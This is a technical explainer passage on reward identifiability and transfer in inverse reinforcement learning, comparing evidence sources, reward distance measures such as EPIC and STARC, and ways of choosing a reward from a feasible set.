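The same condition can be used to compare how informative different data sources are. If any two rewards that produce the same f also produce the same h, then f is at least as informative about the reward as h. It follows that processing the data can't add information about the reward. For example, if the expected returns of all the actions leave the reward too ambiguous for some use, so does any policy computed from those returns.

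The table applies the test to several kinds of evidence. It assumes unlimited data, known noise levels and a reward that depends only on the state and action:

| Evidence | Best policy, same environment | Ranking of all policies, same environment | Best policy, other transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert | yes | no | no |
| Noisy expert | yes | yes | no |
| Perfect comparisons of whole trajectories | only if outcomes are certain | no | no |
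| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | yes | yes | no |
| Noisy comparisons of all fragments | yes | yes | yes |

Most sources are enough to find the best policy in the same environment, because that policy depends only on which actions have a gap of zero. Potential shaping and changes of scale don't alter which actions those are.

Perfect comparisons are the exception because they reveal only the order of the returns. The order is enough if the outcome of every action is certain, since the best policy then follows the top-ranked trajectory from each starting state. If outcomes are uncertain, a policy produces a mixture of trajectories, and the best policy is the one with the highest average return. Two rewards can rank all the trajectories identically yet make different policies best on average, as in the gamble whose prize was either 9 or 11.

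The "yes" for an optimal expert holds under two assumptions. First, the expert must take every best action at least some of the time. Otherwise the zero reward fits any behaviour, and an agent that optimises it may do anything. Second, the expert must visit every state. If it always starts in state 2 of the example and stays there, a reward of 1 for staying in either state fits its behaviour. An agent with this reward behaves correctly if it starts in state 2, but never leaves state 1 if it starts there.

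Skalse and colleagues mention that training may not reach the optimal policy, which is a reason to want a reward that ranks all policies correctly. Suppose the staying reward is true and an engineer has two flawed robots, one that always stays and one that always moves. If they start equally often in each state, the robot that stays has an average return of 1 and the robot that moves has an average return of 0. Now change the reward for staying in state 1 from 0 to −3. The best policy is still to move to state 2 and stay there, so an optimal expert's behaviour fits this reward too. But the average return of the robot that stays falls to −2, so an engineer using this reward would choose the robot that moves, which is worse under the true reward.

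### Combining sources

Some pairs of sources can't be ranked by how much ambiguity they leave, because each rules out a change to the reward that the other allows. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either one alone, since the combination rules out both changes.

A noisy expert and a perfect judge of single steps are one such pair. In the two-state environment, the expert leaves the potential Φ open, while the judge reveals only the order of the four rewards. Under the staying reward, the judge finds staying in state 1 and moving out of it equally good, since both earn 0. Shaping adds −0.5Φ(1) to the first of these rewards and 0.5Φ(2) − Φ(1) to the second. The tie survives only if Φ(1) = Φ(2), so the combined evidence identifies the reward up to a constant. (This depends on an exact tie. Other answers from the judge would give only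 inequalities.)

If one source is at least as informative as the other, combining them is no better than using that source alone. Skalse and colleagues observe that most sources seem to have similar ambiguities within a single environment, because potential shaping doesn't change the data from many of them. For example, comparing whole trajectories from state 1 adds nothing to unlimited data from a noisy expert. They suggest using several environments instead.

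### Why transfer can fail completely

The last column of the table assumes that the reward doesn't depend on the next state. Without that assumption, Skalse and colleagues prove a much worse result about transfer (their Theorem 4.2). For any true reward and any change in the transition probabilities, we can pick any number for each state and action whose transition probabilities changed. There is then a reward that has the same average over next states as the true reward for every state and action in the original environment, but whose averages in the new environment are the numbers we picked for those states and actions.

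The rewards of 100 for landing on the left and −100 for landing on the right, which misled an observer with slightly wrong transition probabilities, work the same way here. They cancel when the two outcomes are equally likely, but not when the probabilities change. To meet a given target, such a reward must satisfy two linear equations, one for each environment. A solution always exists because two different lists of probabilities can't be multiples of each other.

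The theorem puts no limit on the size of the rewards. If they had to lie between −1 and 1, a small change in the transitions would do limited damage. For example, raising the probability of landing on the left from 0.5 to 0.6 could change an average reward of zero by at most 0.2.

The problem does not arise for rewards that depend only on the state and action, because they leave nothing to redistribute between outcomes. Skalse and colleagues note that one can rewrite a next-state reward in this form by adding extra states to the environment, but the observer may have no data about those states. Leaving the next state out of the reward is therefore an assumption about what the agent wants. Comparisons avoid the problem when the judge sees each outcome, for outcomes that can occur in the original environment.

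### When transfer works

If a reward depends only on the state and action, observing experts in two sufficiently different environments identifies it up to a constant, and it then transfers to any transition dynamics. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that passing the rank test isn't enough when the observer has to estimate the experts' policies from demonstrations.

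In their example, a good state has a reward of 1 and a bad state has a reward of 0. In one environment, the agent lands in the bad state 75% of the time whatever it does. In the other, it lands there 25% of the time, except that one action in the bad state raises that probability by a small amount β. The two environments pass the rank test for any β above zero. But with β = 0.01, a discount factor of 0.9 and a noise level of 1, the expert picks the harmful action about 49.8% of the time, and would pick it about 50.2% of the time if it preferred the bad state. An observer would need tens of thousands of observations to tell the true reward from its negative. Confusing the two would matter in a third environment where the agent can choose whether to leave the good state. There, the noisy agent leaves on 34% of its visits with the true reward and on 64% with the negative reward.

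Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. In the two-state environment, the potential Φ(1) = 1, Φ(2) = −1 adds (−0.5, −1.5, 0.5, 1.5) to the four rewards. After the rewiring, it adds (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5). Apart from constant shifts, each vector gives the only direction along which demonstrations from its environment can't identify the reward, and the angle between the two is 37°. In larger environments, the relevant angle is the smallest one between an unidentified direction from one environment and one from the other, again ignoring constant shifts.

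Suppose both experts come within ε of optimal under the inferred reward. The return lost in any new environment is then at most a constant times

ε / sin²(angle/2).

For an angle of 37°, the bound is 10ε. If the rewiring took effect only 10% of the time, the angle would be 3.5° and the bound would be about a hundred times larger.

The constant in the theorem can also be very large. For the usual entropy bonus, it includes a factor exp(2R/((1 − γ)λ)), where R is the largest reward and λ the noise level. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, this factor alone is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and describe only the worst case. The theorem is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for deciding how many demonstrations to collect.

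They also prove that a reward learned from a single expert transfers approximately to environments close to the original. The possible loss in the new environment grows with the square of the sine of the largest angle between the hidden directions. This fits the example, where an agent with the arriving reward still does best to move to state 2 and stay there when the rewiring takes effect 10% of the time.

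In their experiments, two experts crossed a grid with wind from different directions, and the researchers tested the inferred reward under a third wind and with the actions shifted. Stronger wind increased the angle between the experts' environments, brought the inferred reward closer to the true one, and reduced the loss of return.

Rolland and colleagues show that observing two experts with different discount factors in the same environment is enough to plan exactly for any third discount factor if one action's transition matrix commutes with all the others. An action that leaves the state unchanged, such as "stay" in their example, meets this condition.

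Villin and colleagues divide the loss in a new environment into two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from directions of the reward that matter in the new environment but that none of the observed environments reveals, so more demonstrations from those environments can't reduce it.

They tested this on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations, and the table gives its worst loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 environments it had not seen. The training sets contained ten environments, which differed from each other either to a similar degree or very unevenly:

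| Method | Evenly varied training set | Unevenly varied training set |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, most informative environment each time | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| IRL, Kleine Buening and colleagues' choice | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

The inferred reward transferred worse than the cloned policy when the demonstrations came from only one environment. Inferring a reward for transfer seems worthwhile only if the demonstrations come from varied environments.

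### How far apart are two rewards?

Subtracting one reward from another is a poor way to compare them. The staying and arriving rewards differ by as much as 2 on a single step, yet they are equivalent in the original environment. A useful distance measure has to exclude differences that don't affect behaviour.

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance between reward functions in 2020, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It adjusts each reward by averages that cancel any potential shaping, then computes the correlation ρ between the adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of states, actions and next states. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. A small EPIC distance limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising one reward when the other is true. This limit holds for any transition dynamics, but it is only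 informative if the chosen distribution gives enough weight to the steps the agent will take.

EPIC doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities, so it also counts steps that can't happen, such as staying in state 1 and landing in state 2. With equal weight on every combination of state, action and next state, the distance between the staying and arriving rewards is 0.44.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances that Skalse and other colleagues introduced in 2023, does use the transition probabilities. To compute one of these distances:

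1. Remove from each reward everything that shaping, or redistribution between next states, could have added in this environment.
2. Rescale what remains to a standard size.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

Suppose step 1 keeps the smallest reward equivalent to the original, and step 3 takes half the straight-line distance. Then the distance between the staying and arriving rewards is 0 in the original environment and 0.51 after the rewiring.

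If the STARC distance between two rewards is small, a policy change that looks like an improvement under one can't do much harm under the other. The harm, as a share of the range between the best and worst returns, is at most a constant times the distance. There is also a lower bound on the worst-case harm, so a large distance means that some apparent improvement would be harmful. Both bounds apply only to the environment used in the calculation, so an auditor who wants to predict behaviour elsewhere has to compute the distance there. The distances of 0.63 to 0.85 in Patel and colleagues' toxicity experiments are too large for the guarantee to offer much reassurance.

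Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a related distance, without the rescaling, to prove their transfer results. For noisy experts, they show that the lost return lies between two multiples of the squared distance. The upper bound lets them predict performance from the distance, and the lower bound lets them estimate the distance from how well the inferred reward explains the expert.

### Choosing one reward from the feasible set

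When different feasible rewards lead to different results, an observer still has to choose a reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the one whose worst possible error for the intended use is smallest. They show that this reward can lie outside the feasible set.

In their example, a driver who is late does 100 km/h where the limit is 50. The driver may always drive that fast, or only when late. For a day with time to spare, the two feasible rewards predict speeds of 100 and 50 km/h, so choosing either risks an error of 50 km/h. A reward that predicts 75 km/h is certainly wrong, but its error can't exceed 25 km/h.

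The same reasoning applies to the rewired environment. Suppose an observer knows only that the true reward is either the staying or the arriving reward, and wants to estimate how much more return an agent starting in state 1 would get by going to state 2 than by remaining in state 1. The difference is 1 under the staying reward and −2 under the arriving reward. Guessing one of these values risks an error of 3, while using their average, −0.5, limits the error to 1.5. But the observer still doesn't know which plan is better, because the true difference may be positive or negative.

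If the measure of error is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, the best choice of reward can at most halve the worst-case error. The return lost by planning with the wrong reward has neither property, so choosing well can help much more. For example, an optimal expert in the original environment is consistent with both the staying reward and the zero reward. An observer who picks the zero reward may end up with any policy, because every policy is optimal under it. Picking the staying reward is safe, since its best policy is also optimal under the zero reward. This partly justifies Kim and colleagues' choice of the reward that most separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline, at least for planning in the same environment.

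The best reward to choose depends on the use, so Lazzati and Metelli would compute a different one for each use. With their approach, the observer can also calculate in advance how large the error could be, since this depends only on the evidence and the use. If the error could be too large, the observer needs more evidence. The calculation assumes that the true reward is in the feasible set, so a wrong model of the demonstrator or the judge would invalidate it.

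Lazzati and Metelli also study the average of the whole feasible set in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025). For an optimal expert who visits every state, suppose the unknown gaps range from 0 to some maximum C and the values V range symmetrically around zero. The average reward is then 0 for the expert's action and −C/2 for every other action. In the two-state environment, this reward does not favor being in state 2, so an agent with it copies the expert and, after the rewiring, chooses "move" in state 1 forever.

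### Demonstrations and comparisons together

Lazzati and Metelli tested their method on a simulated road where an agent meets balls (worth 0.7), squares (0.1) and triangles (0.2). To estimate how much better it was to steer left than right, they combined six pieces of feedback, including demonstrations, comparisons of policies and comparisons of single trajectories.

The true difference was 0.39. The feasible rewards gave differences from −0.62 to 1.02, and the method's estimate was the midpoint, 0.20. Its worst-case error was 0.82, compared with 1.64 for an arbitrary feasible reward. The experiment measured ambiguity, and much of it remained, because the feasible differences included both negative and positive values and so didn't show which direction was better. The chosen reward also valued squares at 0.48 and triangles at 0.02, which reverses their true order. Lazzati and Metelli didn't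 repeat the calculation with only one kind of feedback, so the result doesn't show how much the combination helped.

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with human preferences on a larger scale, in nine Atari games. Their agent beat an imitation baseline in seven of the games and exceeded human performance in two. The demonstrations also gave the agent a head start in learning to play, so its higher scores don't show that the combined evidence narrowed down the reward.
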